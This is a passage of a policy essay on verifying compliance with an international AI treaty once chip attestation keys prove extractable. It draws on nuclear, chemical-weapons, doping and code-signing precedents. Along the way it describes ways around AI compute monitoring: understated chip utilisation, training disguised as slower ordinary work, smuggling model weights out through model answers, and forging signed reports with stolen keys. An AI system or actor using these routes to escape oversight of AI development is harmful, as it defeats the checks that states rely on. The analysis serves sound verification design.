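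Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibres, give the host a copy of everything that goes to the monitor. Both sides receive the hashes at almost the same time and can record when they arrived. This record would still be usable even if every attestation key in State A's accelerators were compromised.

It would be much less useful if State A hadn't kept the traffic, since a hash can confirm data but not recreate it. Nobody has yet tested the full design in hardware. The taps also don't stop a host from hiding information in its models' answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case a data centre with 200,000 accelerators could smuggle out 40 megabits a second this way, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in under three days. The taps are meant to stop the results of secret work from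 leaving the building, and they don't directly show whether the work took place.

Taps between the chips inside the building would reveal more about the work, but Baker and colleagues calculate that recording everything at a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. In practice, only samples or hashes from Year 1 would remain in Year 3.

### Electricity meters

Meters can help the monitor work out how many hours the chips were running, and it can then ask whether the declared work accounts for all of them. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. One version uses the formula

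hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a task really achieves.

A small error in the assumed utilisation can hide a lot of computing. Suppose State A's 10,000 accelerators run all year, which makes 87.6 million chip-hours, and the monitor assumes 40% utilisation. The declared work seems to account for every hour. But if State A's engineers actually reached 50%, the work took only 70.1 million hours, and State A had the equivalent of 2,000 accelerators free all year for undeclared work. Utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. If the monitor assumes a high figure to be safe, an honest state with mediocre engineers will be unable to account for all its hours.

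Records of power use may help check old signatures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an inspector briefly watch an approved task, with access to the code, and record how much power the chips draw. If later readings match this baseline, the inspector needs no further access. Without a baseline, a state might disguise training as ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% slower. For State A, the monitor would need baselines from Year 1, because the software and the models will have changed since then.

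The accelerators' keys don't protect the meter readings, so compromising those keys doesn't make the readings less trustworthy. Somebody still has to show that State A didn't tamper with the meters, run a hidden cable around them or edit the readings.

### Inspectors, staff and spies

Inspectors who arrive in Year 3 can count the chips and look for signs of tampering, but they need old camera footage and notes to learn what the data centre was like in Year 1. They could also ask to read the old code, which requires no new technology. State A may have good reasons to refuse, because the code and models could be among its most valuable secrets.

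Inspectors could also interview staff beyond the few hardware specialists who might have forged reports. Baker and colleagues count 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out others who might notice a violation, such as data-centre staff. There could be fewer people to interview as AI takes over more of the engineering.

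Intelligence agencies don't need State A's cooperation, and they may have been collecting evidence on it since before Year 1. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But an agency may be unwilling to share its evidence for fear of exposing its sources. If State A's rival State B says it has an intercepted message proving that State A cheated, the treaty body has to judge how likely State B would be to make that claim if it were false.

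### Continuity of knowledge

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when part of a record is missing. They call an unbroken record of what has happened to nuclear material and equipment "continuity of knowledge". The IAEA maintains it with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Its newest cameras protect their data with three layers of cryptography and several physical safeguards, so one leaked key does not necessarily make the footage unreliable.

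*Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, by researchers at Purdue University and two US national laboratories, treats confidence in a safeguards record as a matter of degree. That confidence depends on the time since the last measurement, what surveillance covered, whether the data are authentic, how the equipment is known to fail, and how many kinds of data there are. A problem with authenticity would lower confidence, but the other factors would still count.

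Nuclear monitoring in Iran has tested this in practice. Under Iran's 2015 deal with world powers, the IAEA monitored, among other things, Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's voluntary measures. According to the IAEA (2022), Iran and the agency then agreed to keep the monitoring equipment running and to leave the recordings in Iran under seal. The IAEA couldn't look at the recordings, but it hoped to use them to fill the gap if Iran returned to the deal.

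In June 2022 Iran decided to remove this equipment, including 27 cameras. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) reported that IAEA head Rafael Grossi warned Iran could now make centrifuges and move them to unknown places.

The removal also cast doubt on the period before it. The IAEA said it could no longer have "full confidence" that Iran would have declared all the centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate it had made since February 2021, although the equipment had been recording for most of that time. But the agency did not reject the sealed recordings. In September 2022 the IAEA (2022) set out what addressing the gap would require. Iran would have to supply complete and accurate records and accept extra safeguards measures, and inspectors would have to establish whether the recordings were complete and accurate.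 Even then, it would be hard to reconcile Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water with what the agency had known before February 2021.

Three years later, the IAEA (2025) reported that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water, and ore concentrate. For example, inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but without a record of production they don't know how many there should be.

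Enriched uranium is different because the IAEA had an earlier inventory to compare with. *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (Associated Press, 2025) reported that the agency had also lost continuity of knowledge of this material at the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. If inspectors get back in, they can measure what is there and see how much is missing. They hadn't been able to do so as of November 2026, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

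State A's accelerators are like the uranium, since inspectors can compare a new count with the manufacturer's sales records. The computing those accelerators did in Year 1 is more like the production of centrifuges. If nobody kept a reliable record of it, inspectors who visit later can't tell how much computing was done or what it produced, and a trained model is far easier to hide than a centrifuge.

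The treaty body is worse off than the IAEA in one respect. The IAEA knows when its cameras stopped, whereas the treaty body has a report from State A for every day and doesn't know when, or even if, the reports stopped being true.

### When states start from different estimates

The calculation at the beginning used the same estimate for everybody of the chance that State A is cheating. Suppose instead that State B puts it at 50%, the treaty body at 10%, and State A's closest ally at 1%. They agree on everything else, including that *f* was 0.01 before the disclosure and 0.5 after it.

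| | Starting estimate | Clean report, key thought safe | Clean report, key compromised | One clean check as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State B | 50% | 1.0% | 33% | 9.1% |
| Treaty body | 10% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| State A's ally | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

While the key seemed safe, a clean report led all three to put the chance of cheating at 1% or less, almost regardless of their opinions of State A. After the disclosure, State B puts it at one in three and the ally at one in two hundred. Neither has made a mistake or argued in bad faith. A strong signature let them agree without trusting each other, but now that it is weaker, their estimates depend more on what they already thought of State A.

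More evidence can bring the two states' estimates closer again. If three independent checks, each able to catch 80% of violations, found none, State B's estimate of the chance of a violation would fall to 0.4%. But State B may think each check catches only 30%, in which case it would need eleven such results to get below 1%.

Governments can interpret the same gap in information differently, as the case of Iran shows. Liechtenstein reported that in November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring couldn't go ahead while the United States was threatening to attack, and that the agency called its lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern". Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state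 broadcaster. Applying Bayes' rule requires estimating how likely a country with nothing to hide would be to keep inspectors out after being bombed, and Tehran and Washington are unlikely to agree on that estimate.

A treaty body could avoid part of the dispute by publishing how strong the evidence is and letting each state apply it to its own starting estimate. In the invented example, a clean report divided the odds of a violation by 100 before the disclosure and by 2 after it. States would still argue about these factors, because *f* depends on how good State A's engineers are and when they learned of the flaw.

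States could also agree on a rule before anyone is under suspicion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, notes that arms agreements often use numerical limits to avoid disputes over the meaning of words. A treaty could provide that, after a compromise, a finding stands if two listed checks that don't use the broken key covered 90% of the declared chip-hours and found nothing. This rule would be crude, and any numbers chosen would be arbitrary, but the states would have accepted them before knowing whom the rule would help.

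A state that knows the list can concentrate on defeating those two checks. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the tests so that everyone can examine them, while keeping others secret. They also cite an arms control study that recommends a permanent commission of experts to deal with ambiguous evidence. Such a commission might get State B and State A's ally to agree on whether a particular meter was working in March of Year 1, but probably not on the chance that State A cheated.

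## The view that closed findings stand until a decisive new fact appears

There is nearly always another meter or witness to consult about an old year, so weighing evidence could go on indefinitely. Courts avoid this by closing a case and setting strict conditions for reopening it. A treaty body that did the same would let its findings for Year 1 and Year 2 stand until somebody discovered a fact that would have changed them.

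One argument for closing findings is that governments act on them. After the treaty body found State A compliant in Year 1, State B may have relaxed its export controls on chips or delayed its own AI project, and it can't undo all of that in Year 3. Governments would be slower to take such steps if a finding could lapse whenever a researcher published a flaw. State A would also have less reason to comply if it could never get a lasting finding of compliance.

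An unlimited right to reopen findings would also invite harassment. A rival could demand repeated reviews, and each would oblige State A to open its data centres and records. Researchers find flaws in chips' security features so often that the rival would nearly always have a pretext.

Lawyers would add that the possibility of forgery is not evidence that it happened. If a lock maker announces that its locks can be picked, its customers don't conclude that they have been burgled, but they do check whether anything is missing. It is less obvious what should happen to the old finding while the treaty body makes a similar check.

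### Article 61

The clearest legal test is in the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that settles disputes between states. Article 60 makes the court's judgments final and without appeal. Article 61 lets a party apply for revision on five conditions:

1. The party has discovered a fact that would be a decisive factor in the case.
2. Neither the court nor that party knew the fact when the court gave its judgment.
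3. The party's ignorance was not due to negligence.
4. The party applies within six months of discovering the fact.
5. No more than ten years have passed since the judgment.

Punzhin (2019) explains in *Procedural law of the International Court of Justice* that an application fails if it does not meet every one of these conditions. The court first decides whether the new fact exists and is serious enough to reopen the case, and only then reconsiders the judgment. It may also require the applicant to comply with the judgment before admitting the application. Under a similar rule, State B might have to keep complying with a finding while it asked the treaty body to reopen it.

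Few states have tried this, and the early attempts went badly. Geiß (2003) notes that until shortly before he wrote, the court had delivered only one judgment on revision, in which it unanimously rejected a request from Tunisia. Tunisia had learned the exact boundary of a Libyan oil concession, but the court thought Tunisia could have found it earlier with ordinary diligence.

Two more applications failed in 2003. In *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 July 1996* (2003), Yugoslavia argued that its admission to the United Nations in 2000 showed that it had not been a member in 1996. The court replied that a new fact must already have existed when the judges ruled, and the admission came later. El Salvador applied on 10 September 2002 to revise a judgment of 11 September 1992, one day before the ten-year limit expired (International Court of Justice, 2003). It had new evidence that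 a river on its border with Honduras had once changed course. The judges found that the evidence was not decisive, because the 1992 ruling on that stretch of border rested on El Salvador's own conduct in earlier negotiations.

### A published flaw as a new fact

If the treaty had copied Article 61 and State B applied on 1 October of Year 3 to reopen both findings, its application would be within the time limits. The six months from the publication of the flaw run until 1 March of Year 4, and the ten-year limits expire at the end of Year 11 and Year 12. Whether State B met the other conditions would depend on which fact it relied on.

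The flaw is the easiest fact to prove. It was in the chips when the treaty body made both findings, and as far as anyone can tell, outsiders didn't know about it. State A could still accuse State B of negligence, because researchers had been extracting attestation keys since at least 2018 and a careful government might have insisted on independent checks from the start. State B's best answer is that knowing chips can have flaws is different from knowing about this flaw. But if State B's intelligence service had found the flaw in Year 2 and kept quiet, the application would fail, because the fact would not have been new to State B.

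Whether the flaw is decisive depends on what the finding means. If it means that State A obeyed the treaty, the flaw doesn't contradict it, because a state with flawed chips can obey a treaty. If it means that the treaty body had enough evidence to conclude that State A obeyed, the flaw may well be decisive, because a body that knew the keys were extractable might have declined to conclude anything. In the invented calculation in the previous section, the disclosure alone lowered confidence to just below a 95% threshold. Treaty drafters should therefore specify which meaning a compliance finding has.

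State B could rely instead on the trace of misuse from 1 July of Year 2. The trace is better evidence of wrongdoing, but it can reopen only one of the findings. The misuse had not yet happened when the treaty body closed Year 1, so State B would have the same problem as Yugoslavia unless it could show that someone had extracted a key earlier. For Year 2, it would still have to connect the misuse to the reports the treaty body relied on.

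Proof that State A forged a large share of its Year 2 reports would almost certainly be decisive for that year, but nobody has such proof on 1 September of Year 3. A published key extraction is therefore better described as a reason to look for a decisive fact than as one itself, at least where the finding is about State A's conduct.

Article 61 gives an applicant little help in finding a new fact. The applicant must already have the fact when it applies, which is reasonable for a government that can search its own archives and maps. But State B's evidence, if it exists, is in State A's data centres. If State A could turn inspectors away because the year was closed, they might never find the fact needed to reopen it. A treaty that makes its findings final therefore also needs to let inspectors investigate a closed year while its finding remains in force.

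### Whether inspectors' findings were ever final

Article 61 applies to the court's own judgments, not to inspectors' findings. A treaty could borrow its wording, but the two kinds of decision differ. The court settles a dispute between states that have each argued their case, and its decision binds only them. A treaty body may find State A compliant without anyone having argued the opposite, and all the other parties then use the finding to decide what to do.

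Opponents of finality say such findings are periodic assessments, which the next assessment can always correct. A doctor who learns that last year's scanner was faulty doesn't need proof that the patient is ill before ordering another scan. On this view, State B doesn't need a decisive fact, and the treaty body can report what it now believes about Year 1.

American and Soviet practice supports this. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, explain that the two countries' nuclear treaties did not set up an independent organisation to rule on compliance. Each side judged the other's conduct and raised concerns in a joint commission. Podvig and Woolf call compliance assessments "almost always a matter of judgment", sometimes based more on politics than on technical evidence.

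One of their cases is a large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The United States raised the matter in 1983, and the Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. It eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance. The United States did not first have to overturn an earlier finding of Soviet compliance.

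According to Podvig and Woolf, the two countries designed their checks to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. By this standard, a past violation matters mainly for its effect on the present. With AI, that effect could be considerable, since in Year 3 State A could still be using a model it secretly trained in Year 1.

The argument against finality is persuasive about what the treaty body should believe, but it leaves out what other states have already done relying on the finding. A treaty could let the body revise its assessment at any time while protecting states from claims over steps they took in good faith under the earlier assessment.

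### Iran's past nuclear work

The best-documented dispute over a closed file concerns Iran. On 15 December 2015, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors unanimously ended its consideration of whether Iran had once worked on nuclear weapons. The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* describes the decision as a key step towards lifting sanctions under that year's nuclear deal, so governments did act on it.

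The Board had not cleared Iran. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), which the Board had before it, concluded that until the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work relevant to a nuclear explosive. Iran had also carried out incomplete computer modelling of such a device, some of it between 2005 and 2009. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009. Iran's alterations to buildings and ground at the Parchin military site had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

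The resolution, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), noted that Iran and the agency had completed the agreed steps and that this "closes the Board's consideration of this item". It also asked the agency's head to report at any time if he had reasonable grounds for concern. Iran's foreign minister said the resolution showed that the programme was peaceful, a claim that went considerably beyond what the Board had said.

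In 2018 Israel announced that it had taken an archive of documents about the old programme from Tehran. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) says the agency had paused its investigation in 2015. After evaluating the information it had in 2018 and 2019, the agency asked Iran new questions about possible undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors then found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared.

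*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that in November 2024 the Board asked for this updated assessment of past and present issues. The report, dated 31 May 2025, concluded that three undeclared locations had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, it found no credible indications that such a programme was continuing.

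Much of this added detail to the 2015 assessment, but one conclusion conflicted with it. In 2011 inspectors noticed that several kilograms of natural uranium might be missing from the records of experiments at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000. The agency reassessed the amount in 2014 and decided it was within measurement uncertainty, and the 2015 assessment repeated this. The 2025 report said some of the material from those experiments was still unaccounted for.

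Iran responded that closed findings should stand. In *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated on 3 June, Iran quoted the Board's words about closing the item and said that the new report contradicted them. It added that the agency had declared the questions about one of the three locations closed as early as 2004. It also complained that the agency was relying on forged documents from Israel, which it called its arch enemy.

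On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* (2025). The resolution neither mentions nor reverses the 2015 decision. The violation it identifies is Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Iran's old work prompted the questions, but the Board based its finding on Iran's responses to them.

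The dispute has continued. The Board passed another resolution in November 2025, and Iran then cancelled an agreement to resume inspections at the sites Israel and the United States had bombed, as Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In June 2026 the Board said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had still not remedied its non-compliance. It also noted that the agency, in its annual report for 2025, had been unable to reach a conclusion about Iran's previously declared nuclear material.

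A treaty body could treat State A the same way. It could let the Year 1 finding stand, ask State A to explain the flaw and the trace, and treat a refusal to answer as a new violation. This would work only if the treaty obliged State A to answer questions about past years. It could also be unfair to an honest state that no longer had the records. Iran said it had done all it could to find the origin of the particles and that sabotage was the most likely explanation. This did not persuade the Board, but a state that really had suffered sabotage might have little more to offer.

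### Syria's declared stockpile

A finding can also remain accurate because it covered little. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In January 2016 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, announced that all the declared chemicals had been destroyed.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. An OPCW team had been examining it since 2014 and kept finding gaps, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017, more than a year after the 2016 announcement. The member states suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. They did not need to withdraw the announcement, because it covered only the chemicals that Syria had declared.

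The treaty body could protect itself by making equally narrow findings about State A. For example, it could find that it received a valid report from every declared chip on every day of Year 1. That finding would still be true after the keys leaked, because the signatures did pass the test at the time. But it would be much less useful to State B, which wants to know whether State A is training forbidden models. People also tend to read narrow findings as broad ones.

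### The Sochi bottles

A doping case is a closer parallel to the leaked key. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, officials stored athletes' urine in bottles that were supposed to be impossible to open without visible damage. The law professor Richard McLaren investigated and concluded in 2016 that Russian officials had secretly opened bottles and swapped the contents. Athletes who had tested clean could no longer point to the sealed bottle as proof.

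The International Olympic Committee (IOC) found that 43 Russian athletes had broken the rules, disqualified them from their events in Sochi and banned them from the Olympics for life. All but one appealed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018) decided 39 of the cases on 1 February 2018. It upheld 28 appeals and reinstated those athletes' results. In the other 11, it confirmed the violation but replaced the life ban with exclusion from the next Winter Games.

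The Court of Arbitration for Sport required evidence about each athlete. In the case of the bobsledder Aleksandr Zubkov, it said that proof of a general sample-swapping scheme was not enough, and that the IOC had to show he was personally and knowingly involved. The IOC succeeded because the urine in his samples was his own, as DNA confirmed, but contained more salt than a human body can produce. The judges inferred that he had supplied clean urine in advance and that somebody had added salt to hide the swap. The IOC had only circumstantial evidence against the skier Alexander Legkov, and he won.

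The court's secretary-general, Matthieu Reeb, said that the ruling in the athletes' favour "does not mean that these 28 athletes are declared innocent" (The Week, *Russian Olympic doping ban overturned*). The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA, 2018) protested that all 39 athletes had been part of Russia's systemic doping programme.

By this reasoning, the flaw in State A's chips is like the discovery that the bottles could be opened. To find a violation, the treaty body would also need something like the salt evidence in Zubkov's case. This might be a report supposedly signed by a chip on a day when the chip was in a repair workshop, or a report of work the chip could not have done, together with evidence that State A was responsible.

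The parallel is weaker in that State A has less claim than an athlete to be treated as a bystander. An athlete may not know what officials do with his sample, so there is good reason to ask whether he took part. State A's own government would be the most likely organiser of a forgery in its data centres, although a company could have done it alone.

The court also said that a more serious allegation needs more cogent evidence. The athletes faced disqualification and life bans. State A would face similarly serious consequences if the treaty body declared it in violation, but much milder ones if the body only said that it was no longer sure. The body should therefore need less proof to say that it is no longer sure than to declare a violation.

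### Four responses

The treaty body has more choices than keeping a finding or overturning it.

- **Annotate:** the finding stays in force with a public note that describes the flaw and the evidence affected.
- **Review:** the body re-examines whether the evidence still supports the finding, which stays in force meanwhile.
- **Suspend reliance:** the finding stays on the record, but until the review ends, states may not use it to justify new decisions.
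- **Reverse:** the body replaces the finding, either with a statement that it can reach no conclusion or with a finding of violation.

The body should annotate both findings as soon as the flaw is public. This requires proof only that the flaw is real and was in State A's chips. State A may complain that a note makes it look guilty, so the note should describe the chips and leave out State A's conduct.

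A review should also be fairly easy to get. Article 61 would require a decisive fact first, which is too much to ask when the state under suspicion holds the evidence. State B should only have to show that a finding depended on reports signed with the affected keys, as both findings here do. To limit harassment, the treaty could allow one review for each flaw, with a deadline, and refuse another unless someone presented new evidence.

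Suspending reliance does more damage to State A, so State B should have to show some sign of misuse during the year in question. The trace from 1 July is such a sign for Year 2, and 184 days of that year's reports date from that day or later. For Year 1 there is only the flaw, so the Year 1 finding should remain usable during the review. Any suspension also needs a time limit, because a rival could otherwise get the effect of a reversal by prolonging the review.

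The burden of proof is hardest to assign for a reversal, and the IAEA and the sports court put it on opposite sides. The IAEA's Board found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran hadn't diverted nuclear material to weapons, and left Iran to supply the missing explanations. The Board didn't need to prove diversion. In the doping cases, the accuser had to prove its case against each athlete. Both approaches are defensible because the IAEA was deciding whether it could give an assurance, while the court was deciding whether to uphold a punishment.

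A treaty body could follow the IAEA when it considers withdrawing an assurance and the sports court when it considers declaring a violation. State A holds most of the records, so it should have to produce enough other evidence to save a finding that can no longer rely on its signatures. But it should not be penalized for the loss of anything the monitor was supposed to keep, such as delivery records. If State B wants a finding of violation, State B or the treaty body's investigators should have to prove the violation.

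| Response | Who must show what | Year 1 finding | Year 2 finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotate | Anyone: the flaw is real and affects State A's chips | Yes | Yes |
| Review | State B: the finding relied on affected reports | Yes | Yes |
| Suspend reliance | State B: signs of misuse in that year | No | Yes |
| Reverse to "no conclusion" | State A: enough other evidence to keep the finding | Only if the review undermines the Year 1 reports | Yes, unless other evidence covers the last 184 days |
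| Reverse to "violation" | The accuser: State A broke the treaty | No | Not on the trace alone |

The Year 1 column applies only if the treaty body can prove it received the reports that year and the review finds no sign that the key was extracted earlier. Otherwise, State A would need other evidence to keep the Year 1 finding too.

State A might refuse to take part in the review, arguing that the findings are closed. The treaty body could then withdraw the Year 2 finding for lack of evidence. If the treaty required cooperation, the body could also find that State A had breached it by refusing, without deciding whether anyone had forged a report.

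## Can anyone tell when the compromise began?

The Year 1 finding holds up under review only if nobody discovers that the keys leaked before 1 July of Year 2. Timestamps and logs can't establish when the keys were stolen. Certificate issuers face this problem whenever a software company's signing key leaks, and researchers have measured how well they handle it. The theft of an attestation key is harder to date, mainly because the thief may own the chip.

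### How often issuers choose too late a date

The largest measurement is by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, presented in February 2026. They collected 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files and checked how the issuers had handled the certificates. They counted a revocation date as wrong if it was later than the earliest known malware signed with that certificate. When the date is too late, signatures on malware timestamped before it remain valid.

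Of 1,354 revoked certificates linked to timestamped malware, 322 (23.78%) had a wrong revocation date. This left 2,792 malicious files with signatures that Windows would still accept.

The error rate is much higher among only the certificates for which the issuer tried to name a date. Issuers had used hard revocation for 941 of the certificates (69.5%), and a hard revocation can't be too late because it takes effect from the certificate's first day. All 322 errors must therefore be among the other 413 certificates, an error rate of 78%. That figure is a little unfair to the issuers, because they also revoke certificates when a company has closed or has a newer certificate, and in those cases they weren't trying to date a theft. But the 91 dates that passed could still prove wrong if earlier malware turns up.

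Malware signed with stolen keys took the longest to detect, with an average of 66 days between signing and first detection by VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs. The average was 25 days for malware whose makers had obtained a certificate in a real company's name. The true average for stolen keys is probably higher than 66 days, because the researchers identified thefts mainly from the reasons issuers gave for revoking certificates, and so missed thefts that no issuer recognised.

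Zhao and colleagues also found that the owners of 77.78% of stolen certificates hadn't noticed the theft and kept using them to sign harmless software. State A's chips would likewise keep signing true reports while somebody else signed false ones, so the treaty body can't date the theft by looking for the day the true reports stopped.

Detection would also be slower under a treaty than it is for malware, because a forged chip report goes to one recipient and contains exactly what that recipient hopes to see. Malware reaches many computers, and antivirus companies make money by finding it.

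### Ghost certificates

Some certificates can no longer be revoked at all. Zhao and colleagues call them ghost certificates, and they arise as follows:

1. An issuer signs a developer's certificate with an intermediate key, which has a certificate of its own.
2. The intermediate certificate expires. One European standard then requires the issuer to destroy the private key.
3. Somebody discovers that the developer's certificate signed malware years ago.
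4. To revoke it, the issuer has to publish a signed notice, and Windows by default expects the signature of the intermediate key. That key no longer exists.

The malware's timestamp is older than the expiry, so Windows keeps accepting it indefinitely. The researchers found that of 9,725 unrevoked certificates that had signed malware, 3,789 (38.96%) met the conditions for ghost certificates. In most cases the intermediate certificate had expired, but 411 came from issuers that had gone out of business. A major issuer confirmed to the researchers that it could not revoke a certificate they had reported because an intermediate certificate had expired.

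One ghost certificate, issued in 2016, was used to sign more than 60 harmless programs and later malware, including a program linked to the hacking group APT27. Windows now blocks that program but still accepts other malware signed with the same certificate.

A treaty body could run into this problem with chips. If the manufacturer destroys its certificate-signing key in Year 5 and researchers publish a flaw in Year 6, the manufacturer may have no way to revoke the chips' certificates or correct an invalidity date it had already published, because both require a signature. Windows had no second source for this information, but a treaty body can keep its own signed list of distrusted chips and dates and require its verification software to read it.

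### The 2018 measurement

Kim, Kwon and colleagues studied the same system eight years earlier in *The Broken Shield* (2018). Their figures look very different, partly because they counted different things.

| | Kim and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hard revocations | 17.2% of 5,410 certificates revoked for any reason | 69.5% of 1,354 revoked certificates linked to timestamped malware |
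| Revocation date too late | 45 of 891 soft revocations (5.1%), many with no known malware | 322 of the same 1,354 (23.78%) |
| Delay measured | From detection of malware to published revocation: 171 days on average | From signing to first detection: 66 days on average for stolen keys |

These samples don't show that issuers now use hard revocation four times as often, because most of the certificates in the older sample may have had nothing to do with malware, and an issuer has no reason to revoke a closed company's certificate from its first day. The error rates are also hard to compare, and the 2018 paper reports 45 wrong dates in its text but 62 in a summary table.

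The two delays cover successive stages, so a stolen key can easily stay in use for months. The average of 171 days is largely due to a few very slow cases, the longest of which took 1,553 days; the median was 38 days. The largest dating error was 1,019 days. If the manufacturer of State A's chips made an error that large, it could record the day the flaw became public as the invalidity date when the keys had leaked in November of the year before Year 1. At that point, the chips had not yet signed anything for the treaty.

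To measure these delays, Kim and colleagues had to download the revocation lists every day for five months, because a single list doesn't show when an entry first appeared. They also saw 278 certificates appear on the lists and later disappear. One issuer blamed a fault that removed certificates once they expired.

### Estimating what nobody has found

The key must have been stolen by the date of its earliest known misuse, but it could have been stolen earlier. Suppose a forger submits one false report a week, and investigators have a 5% chance of eventually recognising each one. On average they will miss the first 19, so the earliest forgery they recognise will date from more than four months after the first.

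Kim and colleagues estimated how much misuse goes unseen with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one search finds *n*₁ cases, a second finds *n*₂, and *p* cases appear in both, then the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *p*.

They applied this to certificates that had signed malware, using data from the security company Symantec for one search and VirusTotal for the other. The estimated total was on average 2.74 times the number found by the two searches combined, so nearly two thirds had appeared in neither. The real share may be higher, because the formula assumes that the searches are independent. Security companies share their finds, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

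A treaty body could let two teams search State A's reports separately. If one found 12 forgeries and the other 10, with 4 in common, the estimated total would be 30, of which the teams would have found 18. The estimate doesn't show when the 12 undetected forgeries were made, but it gives good reason to doubt that the earliest forgery is among those found.

### Chips that stay trusted after a flaw is public

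With chips, even the end of the compromise window can be unclear. State A's manufacturer revoked the keys on the day the flaw became public, but Intel has often taken longer with SGX.

Van Schaik and colleagues measured how quickly fixes for SGX reached computers. An SGX machine derives its attestation keys before the operating system loads, and SGX doesn't trust the operating system. On the machines they studied, a fix that restored trusted status therefore had to come through the BIOS, the start-up software from the computer or motherboard manufacturer. The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and extracted about 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of these were the first to fix a known attestation-breaking flaw on a particular device. For each of six flaws, they counted the days from when it was published to when the fix was released.

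Of the six manufacturers, HP had the shortest median delay, at 25 days, and Lenovo had the longest, at 125 days. The median of the six medians was 52 days. These figures are optimistic, because the researchers assumed that every product that could get a fix eventually did. They also measured when a fix became available, and many owners never install BIOS updates.

A slow fix does less harm if attestation reports show that the machine is out of date. This safeguard failed in 2022. Two flaws became public on 9 August, and the affected machines still passed attestation as "trusted" two months later. Intel had planned to complete TCB recovery by 7 March 2023, 210 days after publication. After the researchers contacted it, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November for some platforms, and popular servers and desktop computers followed in January.

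Even the quicker schedule took 112 days. If State A's manufacturer had taken as long, the keys would have stayed in good standing until 22 December of Year 3, and about 30% of the reports behind a Year 3 finding would have come from a period when anyone with the published research could forge them. The verifier should therefore stop accepting a chip's reports when a flaw becomes public, regardless of the chip's status in the manufacturer's service.

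Van Schaik and colleagues used the delay to extract the master key of Secret, a blockchain that relied on SGX to keep its users' transactions private. Their website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, warned users that "their past transactions may be exposed". They couldn't say whether the transactions had been exposed, because extracting the key in 2022 didn't reveal whether somebody else had extracted it earlier.

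Intel has let operating systems install these fixes on newer SGX platforms, which should shorten the delays. According to LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026), Xeon 7 will be the last Intel processor to include SGX. But the technologies that protect whole virtual machines have also had serious breaks.

### Breaks without a revocation date

*Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises TEE.fail, an attack published on 28 October 2025. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with the highest trust status, and could then sign false reports about any software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation checks while running the work without any protection. The attack requires physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment, whereas earlier researchers had estimated that a comparable setup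 would cost about $170,000.

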